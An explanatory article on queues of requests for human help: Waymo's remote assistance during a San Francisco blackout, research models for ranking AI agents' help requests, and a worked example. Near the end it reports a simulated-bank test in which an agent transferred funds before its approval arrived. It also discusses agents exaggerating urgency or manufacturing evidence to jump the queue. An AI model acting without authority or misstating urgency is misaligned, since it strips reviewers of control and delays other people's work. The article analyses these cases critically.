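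Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, or about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as Waymo had there. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, and Waymo says only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car really needed help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

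### Advice without control

Waymo calls its reviewers remote assistance agents. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The company has not published the number on duty during the power cut.

A reviewer can answer a question about the car's surroundings or suggest a path around an obstacle, but cannot steer or brake, and the car can reject the advice. Waymo described these limits in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. The team also has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training. If advice doesn't get a car moving, somebody usually has to move it in person.

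According to the same letter, a car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed. It keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before a reviewer answers. But a car waiting for confirmation at a dark light had nothing to work on that could lead it to withdraw its request, because its next task was to cross the junction. This hardly matters on a normal day, when answers take seconds. When answers take many minutes, the car blocks the street while it waits for a check it may not have needed.

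Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the breakdown looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

### How the queue filled

Waymo does not disclose how often its cars send requests, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 800 cars share ten reviewers. Each answer takes a reviewer 20 seconds, so together they can give 30 answers a minute. On a normal day each car asks once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute. In the power cut each car asks once for every ten minutes of driving. If all 800 were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute.

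The backlog grows until 500 cars are waiting. The other 300 then send 30 requests a minute, which is all the reviewers can answer.

| Situation | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | Almost none | Seconds |
| Power cut | 500 | 17 minutes |
| Power cut, answers in a different order | 500 | 17 minutes |
| Power cut, twice as many reviewers | 200 | 3 minutes |
| Power cut, cars ask half as often | 200 | 7 minutes |
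| Power cut, cars ask a third as often | Almost none | Seconds |

Answering the requests in a different order only changes which 500 cars are stuck, because every answer takes the same time. That could still matter a lot to a fire crew behind one of them. Cutting the requests by two-thirds clears almost all the streets, and the company doesn't have to find and train another reviewer.

### When a stopped car becomes urgent

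An empty taxi that stops at a quiet junction delays hardly anyone for the first minute. The harm grows as traffic builds up behind it, and can increase sharply within seconds if an emergency vehicle needs the road.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the times for one such case. Dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue at 5.32 pm, and the first crew arrived four minutes later. A Waymo car blocked another crew on the way. At 5.43 a dispatcher rang the company's hotline for emergency services to ask it to move the car, and was still on hold at 5.53.

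City records do not show whether this car was waiting for a confirmation or had stopped for another reason. If it was waiting, its request was the same at 5.43 as when it was first sent, but the consequences of leaving it unanswered had changed. The dispatcher knew this, much as Ruth's daughter knew about the methotrexate, but was on hold, so the information that should have moved the car to the front was also stuck in a queue. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, one of them lasting 53 minutes. The calls took 2 hours 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold.

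The mayor, Daniel Lurie, bypassed the hotline and texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5.46 about the car on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. His first messages got a thumbs-up, and at 8.24 she wrote that all the locations were clear. The city had also needed a text from the mayor in June 2025, after five hotline calls failed to get an effective response. This kind of escalation may work, but few dispatchers can rely on a mayor being available to help.

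Elsewhere, a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41. A minute's delay to an ambulance can do far more harm, but a ranking based only on how long each car had been waiting would have treated the two cars alike.

A shorter queue would not have prevented every obstruction. The first fire crew found a Waymo car in the way when it reached the burning substation at 2.20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. Cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. In a line of stuck robotaxis, for example, answering the last car first would not free it while the cars ahead were still stuck.

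### The order of the answers

No public account describes how Waymo ranked the requests, or whether it ranked them at all. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its system matches a car with an available reviewer certified for that type of request, and that the reviewer then returns to a general pool. It did not explain how the system decides which car gets an answer first. The company withheld its operating procedures as confidential.

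At a hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo said it was creating a triage-type system for prioritising operational issues, according to SFCTA. The system could apply to the cars' requests, calls from dispatchers or the dispatch of tow trucks. Waymo's statement doesn't show what order the reviewers followed in December.

### One answer for many cars

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic lights. Staff also get an alert when such requests suddenly increase. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced the first software updates within days of the power cut.

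A simple calculation shows why this context helps. Suppose one traffic light in 10,000 is out on a normal day, and the cars' cameras mistake one working light in 10,000 for a dark one. Half of the lights that look dark are then working, so a human check is valuable. If 90% of the lights in a region are out, only about one in 90,000 of the lights that look dark is working. The cars were therefore requesting the most checks during the power cut, when a light that looked dark was least likely to be working.

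Waymo describes the confirmation as a check that it is safe and appropriate to cross, which depends on the junction as well as on whether the power is out. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and a car that treated one of those as a four-way stop could drive into the path of traffic an officer had waved through. Every car can use the same answer about the power cut, and cars at the same junction can share an answer about the police officer, but only the car itself can judge whether a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb.

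Sharing one answer among many cars also changes how mistakes spread. If reviewers answer 500 requests separately and get 1% wrong, about five cars get bad advice. If one answer with the same 1% chance of error covers all 500, usually no car gets bad advice, but one time in a hundred they all do. A shared answer therefore deserves more care. A senior reviewer could spend ten minutes on it and still take far less time than the 167 minutes needed for 500 separate answers at 20 seconds each.

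In December, the new alert might have let Waymo suspend service up to 55 minutes earlier, which is the time that passed between the surge and the suspension. Waymo could have gained more time by acting on the dark traffic lights, some of which were known by noon. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its reviewers are and, if necessary, will put fewer robotaxis on the road, add reviewers or move work to another centre.

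### Staffing and response times since the power cut

Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and increased training for hotline staff, but did not say how many staff it had added. It declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic. The city's emergency and fire departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing. The city had sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue before the dispatcher rang the hotline, so a direct link might have kept some cars away without anyone having to answer a phone.

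Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has required robotaxi companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds. This requirement addresses the hold times, but a company could meet it and still take 40 minutes to move a car.

Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation covered seven companies developing self-driving vehicles, none of which would disclose how often remote staff helped their vehicles. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, also criticises Waymo for using reviewers in the Philippines, partly because signals take longer to reach them. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from the American centres. The extra tenth of a second could matter in some situations, but it can't explain the waits of several minutes in December. A shortage of available reviewers could explain them, but Waymo keeps its detailed staffing ratios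 secret. Markey planned a bill that would set standards for reviewers' locations, signal delays and qualifications, and impose reporting requirements.

*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck again after the Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of power. Lurie then asked the state to require both proof that robotaxi systems can cope with large incidents and an override that works when emergency crews need to move a car, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Heavy holiday traffic caused much of that gridlock, so it is weak evidence of whether the blackout software works. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards later that month to stop robotaxis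 from blocking emergency crews. In November California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, but that followed problems in construction zones.

### The risk of asking less

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that Waymo's cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to cross without confirmation. He is probably right about the jams, but it is harder to know how many crashes the confirmations prevent.

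Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the company told the hearing that they did so without incident. Even if the true rate were one crash in 2,300 crossings, 7,000 crossings would pass without a crash about one time in twenty. The total also appears to include crossings that a reviewer had confirmed, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars are without confirmation.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a reviewer. A reviewer with hundreds of cars waiting may well make more mistakes like that, so dropping a confirmation during a surge may reduce safety less than dropping one on a quiet day.

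The blackout mark can also become wrong, because power returns to different streets at different times. If staff leave it in place, a car may too readily classify a working light as dark. Someone has to keep checking the mark against the electricity company's reports and the lights that passing cars detect. A cautious version of the rule would let cars cross ordinary dark junctions without requesting confirmation, but still require it wherever a car also detects a police officer, a fire hose or a blocked lane.

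## Several AI agents asking one person: a 2026 model and its tests

Waymo had about 70 reviewers on duty for its whole fleet, but an office worker who runs several AI agents has to answer all their requests alone. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing programming and office work to agents. They counted the most agents each user had running at once during a week in June 2026. About a third of users outside OpenAI had at least two. Among OpenAI's staff, 89% had at least two and 29% had five or more, but these staff know the tool well and can use it as much as they like, so they are not typical of workers at other companies. The count covers only running agents and probably leaves out those that have stopped to ask a question, so some users may have more agents to look after than these figures suggest.

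*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck. Agents waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This isn't necessarily a problem, because an idle agent does little harm unless somebody needs its work. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the company's study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

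The requests also give little indication of how urgent they are. One Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents sound equally worried about minor and serious problems, which the engineer compared to needing a juice box opened and having sliced a finger. Staff have tried to automate the sorting, for example with an agent that triages the other agents' requests. Neither study measures how well such tools work.

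### Search, work or ask

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, introduce a mathematical model of when agents should ask a person for help and which agent the person should answer first. In their example, two Codex agents are working for the same person. One is preparing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The other is programming a checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

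The model has a fixed batch of tasks, each with its own agent. Every task lacks one piece of information and may also include some independent work. In each short time period, an agent can do one unit of independent work, search existing records once for the missing information, or wait. It can also send a help request. The reviewer is available in each period with probability a, and can then answer one request. An agent can keep working and searching after it asks, and it withdraws the request if it finds the information first. A central controller makes all these choices for the agents.

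The controller tries to minimise the expected value of

Σ(wC + cS + κQ) + ηH,

where the sum runs over the tasks. For each task, C is the number of periods until it is finished, S the number of searches and Q the number of requests sent. H is the total number of answers the reviewer gives. The letter w stands for the task's delay cost per period, which Wang and colleagues call its delay weight. A search costs c, interrupting the reviewer with a request costs κ, and an answer costs η. If a task with a delay weight of 2 takes five periods, two searches at 0.1 each, one request at 0.1 and one answer at 0.5, its total is 10 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 10.8. A withdrawn request still costs κ, but saves η.

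An agent doesn't know whether the information is in the records at all. Let p be the probability that it is, and α the chance that one search finds it if so. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The numerator is the chance that the information is there, that k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that k searches fail for any reason. If p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After two failures, the next search has a 0.075 ÷ 0.55, or 13.6%, chance of success, and after five it has a 2.2% chance.

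An agent that has asked and has no independent work left should keep searching while the reviewer is away, as long as q(k) × (η + w/a) is more than c. A successful search saves η + w/a, which is the cost of the answer plus the cost of waiting an average of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a success saves 3, and the agent should search until five searches have failed. How long it should search before asking depends on κ, the cost of an interruption. It should ask at once if κ is 1.5, but only after three failures if κ is 8.

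### Why an agent with work to do may ask first

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with plenty of independent work should sometimes ask early, even though it could do that work first.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the information is in the records, and a single search settles whether it is. The reviewer is available half the time. The penalty is 0.1 for a search and 1 each for a period of delay, an interruption and an answer. The table compares two ways for one agent to start. An agent that asks at once still searches if the reviewer is away.

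| | Expected cost, search first | Expected cost, ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No independent work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of independent work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

In the top row, searching first costs 1.1 for the first period and finishes the task half the time. Otherwise the agent has to ask, wait two periods on average and get an answer, which costs another 4, so the expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. If the agent asks at once, the task costs 3 when the reviewer is there and 3.6 on average when the reviewer is away, so the expected total is 3.3.

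When the agent still has a unit of work to do, searching first delays that work by one period. If the agent asks at once and the reviewer is there, it does the work while the reviewer answers, and the task still costs only 3. This difference is enough to make asking at once the better choice.

The saving in the bottom row is just 0.05, or 1.4%, and it requires the reviewer to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. The calculation includes a penalty for those extra answers, but it covers only one agent, so it leaves out the delay to anyone else waiting for the same reviewer.

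The result also depends on withdrawal. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, asking at once would cost 4.0, and searching first would be better. With withdrawal, the agent asks sooner and the reviewer answers more often, but the total cost falls. Wang and colleagues conclude that a manager should not judge agents only by how rarely they ask. When they allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of independent work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

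A Waymo car at a dark traffic light was worse off than either agent in the table, because it had no records showing whether the junction was safe.

### Why a request's rank depends on the other requests

With several agents, the simplest policy is to give each request a score and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that any score based only on the task and on the costs and availability of the reviewer fails in some cases. They show this with three agents that have finished their independent work and a reviewer who is always available. A search costs 0.01, and a request and an answer cost 0.05 each. One search settles whether the information is in the records.

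| Agent | Delay weight | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose that only A and B are waiting, and that one can search while the reviewer answers the other. The first period costs 5.11 either way: 5 for the delay to both tasks, 0.1 for the request and the answer, and 0.01 for the search. If the reviewer answers A, B's search fails 90% of the time, and B then needs another period and an answer, which cost 1.1. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10. If the reviewer answers B, A's search fails 25% of the time, and A then needs another period and an answer, which cost 4.1. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135, so it is slightly better to answer A first.

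Now add C, which can only get its answer from the reviewer.

| First answer goes to | Expected cost, A and B waiting | Expected cost, A, B and C waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

B should now go first, although nothing about A or B has changed. Whichever of them still needs the reviewer after the first period delays C by another period, a loss of 0.5. If A went first, B would still need the reviewer 90% of the time, which adds an expected loss of 0.45. If B went first, A would still need the reviewer only 25% of the time, which adds 0.125. The difference of 0.325 outweighs A's earlier lead of 0.035.

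The delay-cost rule would put A first in both queues, because every answer takes one period and A has the highest weight. The rule fails here because A can probably do without the reviewer. Patients can't look up their own treatment, so the example is not a good argument against acuity levels. It also doesn't apply to requests that only a person can settle, such as a request to delete the old copies of customer records. If no search can succeed and no independent work is left, answering in order of delay weight is optimal.

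### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

In principle, a computer can find the best policy exactly by working through every possible state of the queue. But a task with four units of work and a limit of five searches can be in up to 90 states, so four such tasks together can be in up to 66 million. The Pairwise Coordination Policy avoids working through them all by evaluating the tasks individually and in pairs.

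1. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each task as if it had a reviewer to itself.
2. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks sharing one reviewer.
3. Subtract the two separate costs from the cost of the pair. The remainder is the price of sharing the reviewer's attention.
4. At the start of each period, compare the possible plans. A plan covers which request to send, which to answer if the reviewer is available, and what each agent does. Its estimated cost is the cost of this period plus the expected cost of what is left, which is the sum of the separate costs and the pair prices.
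5. Carry out the cheapest plan, see what happens, and go back to step 4.

Suppose two agents can only wait for an answer, their delay weights are 4 and 1, and the reviewer is available half the time. The agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. That should be the agent with the lower weight, so the added weighted delay for this pair is 2 × 1 = 2.

The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information, because the pair calculation then solves the whole problem. It also answers B first in the three-agent example, since at most two agents are left after one answer. The policy is within a factor of two of the optimum when no remaining search can succeed, but there is no general guarantee when searches can still succeed. Wang and colleagues give a test that can confirm the policy is close to optimal in a particular case, but it takes about as much computation as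 solving the case exactly.

Prices for pairs can miss a shortage that only appears in a larger group. Suppose ten agents each have five periods of independent work and the reviewer is always available. Any two of them can get their answers in the last two periods without losing time, so every pair price is zero and delaying the requests seems harmless. But ten answers take ten periods, so if the controller waits until the prices rise, most of the agents will run out of work and sit idle. To address this, Wang and colleagues have the controller choose the plan in which the reviewer answers somebody when two plans look equally good.

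### Results in 864 simulated cases

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 simulated batches of three or four tasks, small enough for the true optimum to be calculated. The batches varied in the amount of independent work, the reviewer's availability, the odds and cost of a search, and the delay weights. The paper compares the policy with three simple rules and a singleton policy. "Always ask" never searches and sends the request with the highest delay weight first. "Random order" also never searches, but picks the next request at random. Under "search once", each agent finishes its independent work, searches one time and asks only if that fails. The singleton policy is the pairwise policy with all pair prices set to zero.

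| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | 1.9% | – |
| Singleton | 1.24% | 21% | 1.1% |
| Always ask | 31% | 236% | 18% |
| Search once | 43% | 138% | 29% |
| Random order | 59% | 331% | 31% |

Coordination between the agents accounts for little of the 18% to 31% savings. The singleton policy ignores how the agents delay one another and still comes within 1.24% of the optimum on average. Most of the improvement therefore comes from weighing whether each agent should search, work or ask, which the simple rules don't do. "Always ask" did badly mainly when the reviewer was often unavailable. It was 60% above the optimum when the reviewer was available a quarter of the time, and 6% above when the reviewer was always available.

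Coordination matters more when there are more tasks. In a separate set of simulations, the pairwise policy saved 2.3% compared with the singleton policy for four tasks and 12.1% for 48. On a personal computer, it took 44 milliseconds to make a decision for 48 tasks. Few people have that many agents waiting at once. For someone with two, the pairwise policy is optimal, but the simpler singleton policy would probably do almost as well.

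The rule for breaking ties was important. When the researchers broke ties in favour of holding requests back, the pairwise policy's worst case rose from 1.9% to 15% above the optimum.

### A test with language-model agents

The researchers then tested real AI agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without knowing how late a delivery the buyer would accept. Its independent work was to extract the current quotes from a list that also held outdated ones and calculate each supplier's full cost. Each search returned six documents, which included the real deadline only if the search succeeded. The rest were decoys, such as old drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the reviewer and always gave the right answer.

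Each batch had four agents with the same delay weight, and each of the four settings had ten batches. Every batch ran under four policies, for a total of 640 purchases. The agents chose the right supplier every time. They also recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the deadline.

| Reviewer available | Cost of a search | Pairwise | Singleton | Always ask | Search once |
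|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The bottom row shows the benefit of pair prices. The first search succeeds 24% of the time. For an agent on its own with no work left, a success saves the answer (0.5) and a wait of four periods (4), so a search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08. That is less than the search cost of 1.5, and no agent searched under the singleton policy. But if a second agent is waiting behind the first, a success also brings that agent's answer forward by four periods, making the search worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04. Under the pairwise policy, the agents searched 3.6 times per batch and needed 3.0 answers, compared with 4.0 under the singleton policy.

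The average saving in that setting was 11.2% per batch compared with the singleton policy, with a standard deviation of 27.2% across batches. With ten batches, the standard error is about 8.6 percentage points, so these runs alone are too few to rule out a saving of zero. Wang and colleagues address this by using their model to score each decision. The average singleton decision added 1.50 to the expected cost, and the average pairwise decision added 0.011. This is convincing evidence that the policy works when the model's assumptions hold. It provides little evidence about whether they do hold, because the researchers set the odds themselves, wrote documents that the agents never misread and replaced the reviewer with a script.

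### Fixed weights, correct answers and known odds

In this model, requests can change places while they wait. After a failed search, an agent is more likely to need the reviewer, and the controller may move its request up. The order can also change when an agent runs out of independent work, or when another request joins or leaves the front of the queue. These changes are all re-triage based on new information. The delay weight, however, stays fixed, so a task can't become more urgent because of something outside it, as happened to the Waymo car near Grant Avenue when a fire crew needed the road. The controller could start again with a new weight, but it would react only after the change, and the guarantees don't cover weights that change.

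The model also rules out triage errors by assuming that the controller knows every weight and probability. Wang and colleagues tested some wrong inputs in 144 batches of four tasks, misstating the chance that the information was in the records, the chance that a search would find it, or the reviewer's availability. The policy's average cost rose to at most 0.74% above the optimum, and the worst single batch was 10.3% above. The singleton policy did slightly better when the controller underestimated the reviewer's availability. The tests didn't include wrong delay weights, which is unfortunate because the Anthropic engineer's complaint about the juice box was that the agents gave no usable sign of those weights.

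The model assumes that answers are always correct and take one period. In practice, a reviewer can name a time zone in seconds but may need half an hour to check whether it is safe to delete a database. A reviewer with a long queue may not read a request's background at all. Hochstein reports an estimate that an Anthropic engineer would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, which has only 168 hours. The model also treats availability in each period as independent, whereas people tend to sit down and answer several requests in a row. Wang and colleagues note that agents should then try to have their requests ready when a session starts.

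### Robots and review queues

Engineers met this problem earlier with robots. Wang and colleagues explain that in 2022 Abhinav Dahiya and colleagues studied how an operator should divide their time among semi-autonomous robots, treating it as a "restless bandit" problem. Such problems are usually handled by giving each robot a number called a Whittle index, roughly the largest penalty for using the operator's time at which helping that robot would still be worthwhile. The operator then helps the robots with the highest numbers. Computing the index separately for each robot works well in many problems of this type, but the three-agent example shows how the resulting ranking can fail when an agent may find its own answer. A restless bandit can still represent a robot that gets worse as it waits, because it allows a robot's condition to change while nobody is helping it.

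Other models from 2026 address which cases should join the queue. In *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026), an AI system estimates how likely it is to get each case wrong, then decides the case or passes it to a human expert. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 2. With no queue, the system should pass on every case with more than a 2% chance of error. If each extra case also adds a loss of 3 by delaying the others, the threshold rises to 5%. Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold rises with the backlog and falls when the AI becomes less reliable. They also find a point beyond which the experts can't keep up under any policy that meets the safety standard. OpenTable's customer-service agents already follow escalation rules that staff can adjust when they are short-handed, and Waymo's blackout setting similarly reduces requests. Wang and Rachev's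 model treats all cases in the experts' queue alike, though, so it can't help with ordering them.

*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) drops the assumption that the odds are known. A chatbot tries each task first, and a person handles the failures, which wait in a separate queue for each type of task. The controller has to learn from experience how often the chatbot succeeds with each type and how quickly the person works. The model penalizes the chatbot's effort and any tasks still unfinished at the end. Compared with a controller that knew both rates from the start, the learning controller incurs an extra penalty that grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. A hundred times as many tasks would mean about ten times the extra penalty, or a tenth as much per task. The model does not penalize waiting itself, so a customer who waits all day and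 gets an answer in the last minute counts the same as one who gets that answer immediately.

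## Re-ranking four AI help requests: a worked example

In this example, unlike in the model by Wang and colleagues, a request's delay cost can change while it waits. The numbers are invented, and the queue is short enough to work out by hand.

Maya runs an online shop with four AI agents, and all four have just sent her a help request. Each answer takes her 10 minutes. Each request adds a cost every minute until she finishes the answer or the agent stops needing it.

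| Request | Question | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| A | Do refunds include the delivery charge? | 4 |
| B | May the agent delete the old copies of the customer records? | 0 until minute 30, then 6 |
| C | Is a 40% price cut in the new price list a mistake? | 1 until minute 10, then 8 |
| D | Which time zone should the sales report use? | 3 until minute 10, then 0 |

Customers are waiting for A's refunds. B can work for half an hour without help, checking the records it has already moved. C has paused halfway through a price update, and other programs will need the price list C has locked from minute 10 onward. D is searching old reports and will find the time zone at minute 10.

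### Three ways to order the queue

Suppose Maya ranks the requests once, by how much harm delaying each one does at the start, which gives A, D, C, B. D's agent finds the time zone while she is working on A, but she doesn't update her list, so she spends the next ten minutes on an answer that nobody needs. If she ranks the requests again at minute 10, D has left the queue and C goes next. If she knows from the start that the harm from delaying C will jump, she answers C first.

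| Policy | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank once (A, D, C, B) | 4 × 10 = 40 | 6 × 10 = 60 | 1 × 10 + 8 × 20 = 170 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 300 |
| Re-rank at minute 10 (A, C, B) | 4 × 10 = 40 | 0 | 1 × 10 + 8 × 10 = 90 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 160 |
| Forecast C's jump (C, A, B) | 4 × 20 = 80 | 0 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 120 |

D's loss is 30 under every policy, because even an immediate answer would arrive only at minute 10. B's loss is zero in the last two rows because Maya finishes answering B at minute 30, just as B's independent work runs out.

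At minute 10, it is more useful to know that D has found its answer than that C has jumped. If D withdraws its request but nobody notices C's jump, C still goes next, because the only other request left is B at zero. The total is 160, the same as with full re-ranking. If C's jump is noticed but D's request stays on the list, Maya answers A, C, D and B, and the total is 220. The withdrawal alone therefore produces the whole saving here. It is probably also the easiest change to report, since an agent can detect when it has found its answer.

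The forecast can be quite unreliable and still be worth using. If C's cost stays at 1, answering A first gives a total of 90, while answering C first gives 120 whether or not the cost jumps. If the jump has probability p, answering A first gives an average total of 90 + 70p, so C should go first whenever p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Forecasts like this are often easier to make for software than for patients, because a program can look up when the next job needs the price list.

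### Events that should trigger a new ranking

| Event | In Maya's queue | Who can report it | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs out of independent work | B, minute 30 | The agent | Tested in simulations |
| An agent withdraws its request | D, minute 10 | The agent | Tested in simulations |
| A deadline gets close | None | Scheduling software | Tested in simulations of general queues |
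| A request starts to block a resource | C, minute 10 | The program that manages the resource | Proposal |
| New evidence of harm appears | None | Often a person outside the system | Proposal |

The first two rows are based on the simulations by Wang and colleagues, who compared whole policies, so their results don't show how much the re-ranking itself contributed.

Agents can't report every change. C's agent is paused, so it can't detect that other programs have started to queue for its lock. Another agent may have crashed. In San Francisco, the dispatcher who knew that a fire crew needed the road was on hold. A scheduled check can find some of these changes by requesting each agent's status and each locked resource's list of waiting programs. By the interval formula for nurses' rounds, a check that takes almost no effort should happen very often, and software could do this one every minute.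 If an agent doesn't reply, the software should keep its request in the queue, because a crashed agent may still be holding a lock. Staff in Nottingham discharged a patient who was on the floor because they took the lack of a reply to mean that the patient had left.

The queue also has to store the information used to rank it. Cloudflare, whose platform runs agents for other companies, gives developers example code that keeps a list of pending approvals. Each entry has an ID, an amount, a description, the requester and the time of the request. It has no field for how much a delay would matter or what the request is blocking, so a developer who wanted to re-rank by either would have to add it.

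### Exaggerated urgency

Now suppose D's agent claims that each minute of delay costs 10, when the true figure is 3. Maya answers D first and re-ranks the rest after every answer, which gives D, C, A, B. The true costs are 30 for D, 10 + 80 = 90 for C, 4 × 30 = 120 for A and 6 × 10 = 60 for B. The total is back to 300, even with re-ranking, because Maya has already spent ten minutes on D by the time she re-ranks the queue.

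D gains nothing from this, since it would have found the time zone at minute 10 anyway. The extra 140 falls entirely on A and B. An honest agent can cause this too, by describing every problem in the same worried tone, which was the Anthropic engineer's complaint about the juice box.

Maya could check the claim without relying on the agent's word, because she can see that no program is waiting for the sales report. If the check takes one minute and she then returns D to its true rank, everything after the check happens a minute later. The total is then 44 + 6 + 98 + 30 = 178, far better than 300.

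Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes a similar rule for the harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools and to the user. An approval request should first show why the harness requires approval, then the agent's description, because an agent can also attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. Joshi marks this rule as tested, which means only that Joshi's own harness follows it. Nobody measured whether the rule improves people's decisions.

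Checking facts misses harm that no program records, such as a customer getting angry on the phone. An agent could also create the fact being checked, for example by locking a file earlier than it needs to.

Another check is to compare the claim with what happened after the request was answered. If D's claims are usually about three times too high, the software can divide its next one by three. This doesn't help the requests that D has already delayed. It can also be unfair to honest agents, because a quick answer prevents the harm that would have proved the claim right. If Maya answers C before minute 10, no program has to wait for the price list, and C's warning looks exaggerated.

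A shop could also limit how many urgent claims an agent may make. That would restrain an agent that calls everything urgent, but D made only one claim, so the total would still be 300. An agent with two real emergencies would have to choose between them. Overslash, a service that manages agents' permissions, sets a cruder limit of three pending approvals per agent, urgent or not, and a fourth pushes out the oldest. This keeps an agent from flooding the reviewer, but the oldest request may have become the most urgent.

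All three checks are proposals when applied to urgency claims. I expect fact-checking to help most, because it is the only one that works before Maya has spent her ten minutes.

### Agents that keep acting while they wait

An agent is safely paused if it does nothing that depends on the missing answer and holds nothing that others need. B meets this standard while it works, because checking records is harmless whatever Maya decides about the old copies. From minute 10 on, C doesn't meet it, because its lock blocks other programs much as a stopped Waymo car blocks traffic.

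*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for the safe version. When an action needs approval, the system saves the exact action, suspends it, and notifies the agent that the request is pending. The agent can then work on other tasks until the decision arrives.

Some agents instead act before their request is answered. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of tests in a simulated bank, includes a task in which an agent must get approval before it transfers funds. In one attempt, an agent using Google's Gemini had approval for $43,650, then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. It requested approval for the larger sum, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The manager approved that amount three minutes and eleven seconds later. The attempt scored zero because the agent had no authority for the transfer when it made it. Another attempt, in which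 the agent waited for the approval and read it before making the transfer, got full marks.

The first agent turned out to be right about the amount, and waiting would have delayed it by only about three minutes. But the manager's answer could no longer change anything. If agents act before the reviewer answers, the queue may seem to work well even though the reviewer has no control over what they do.

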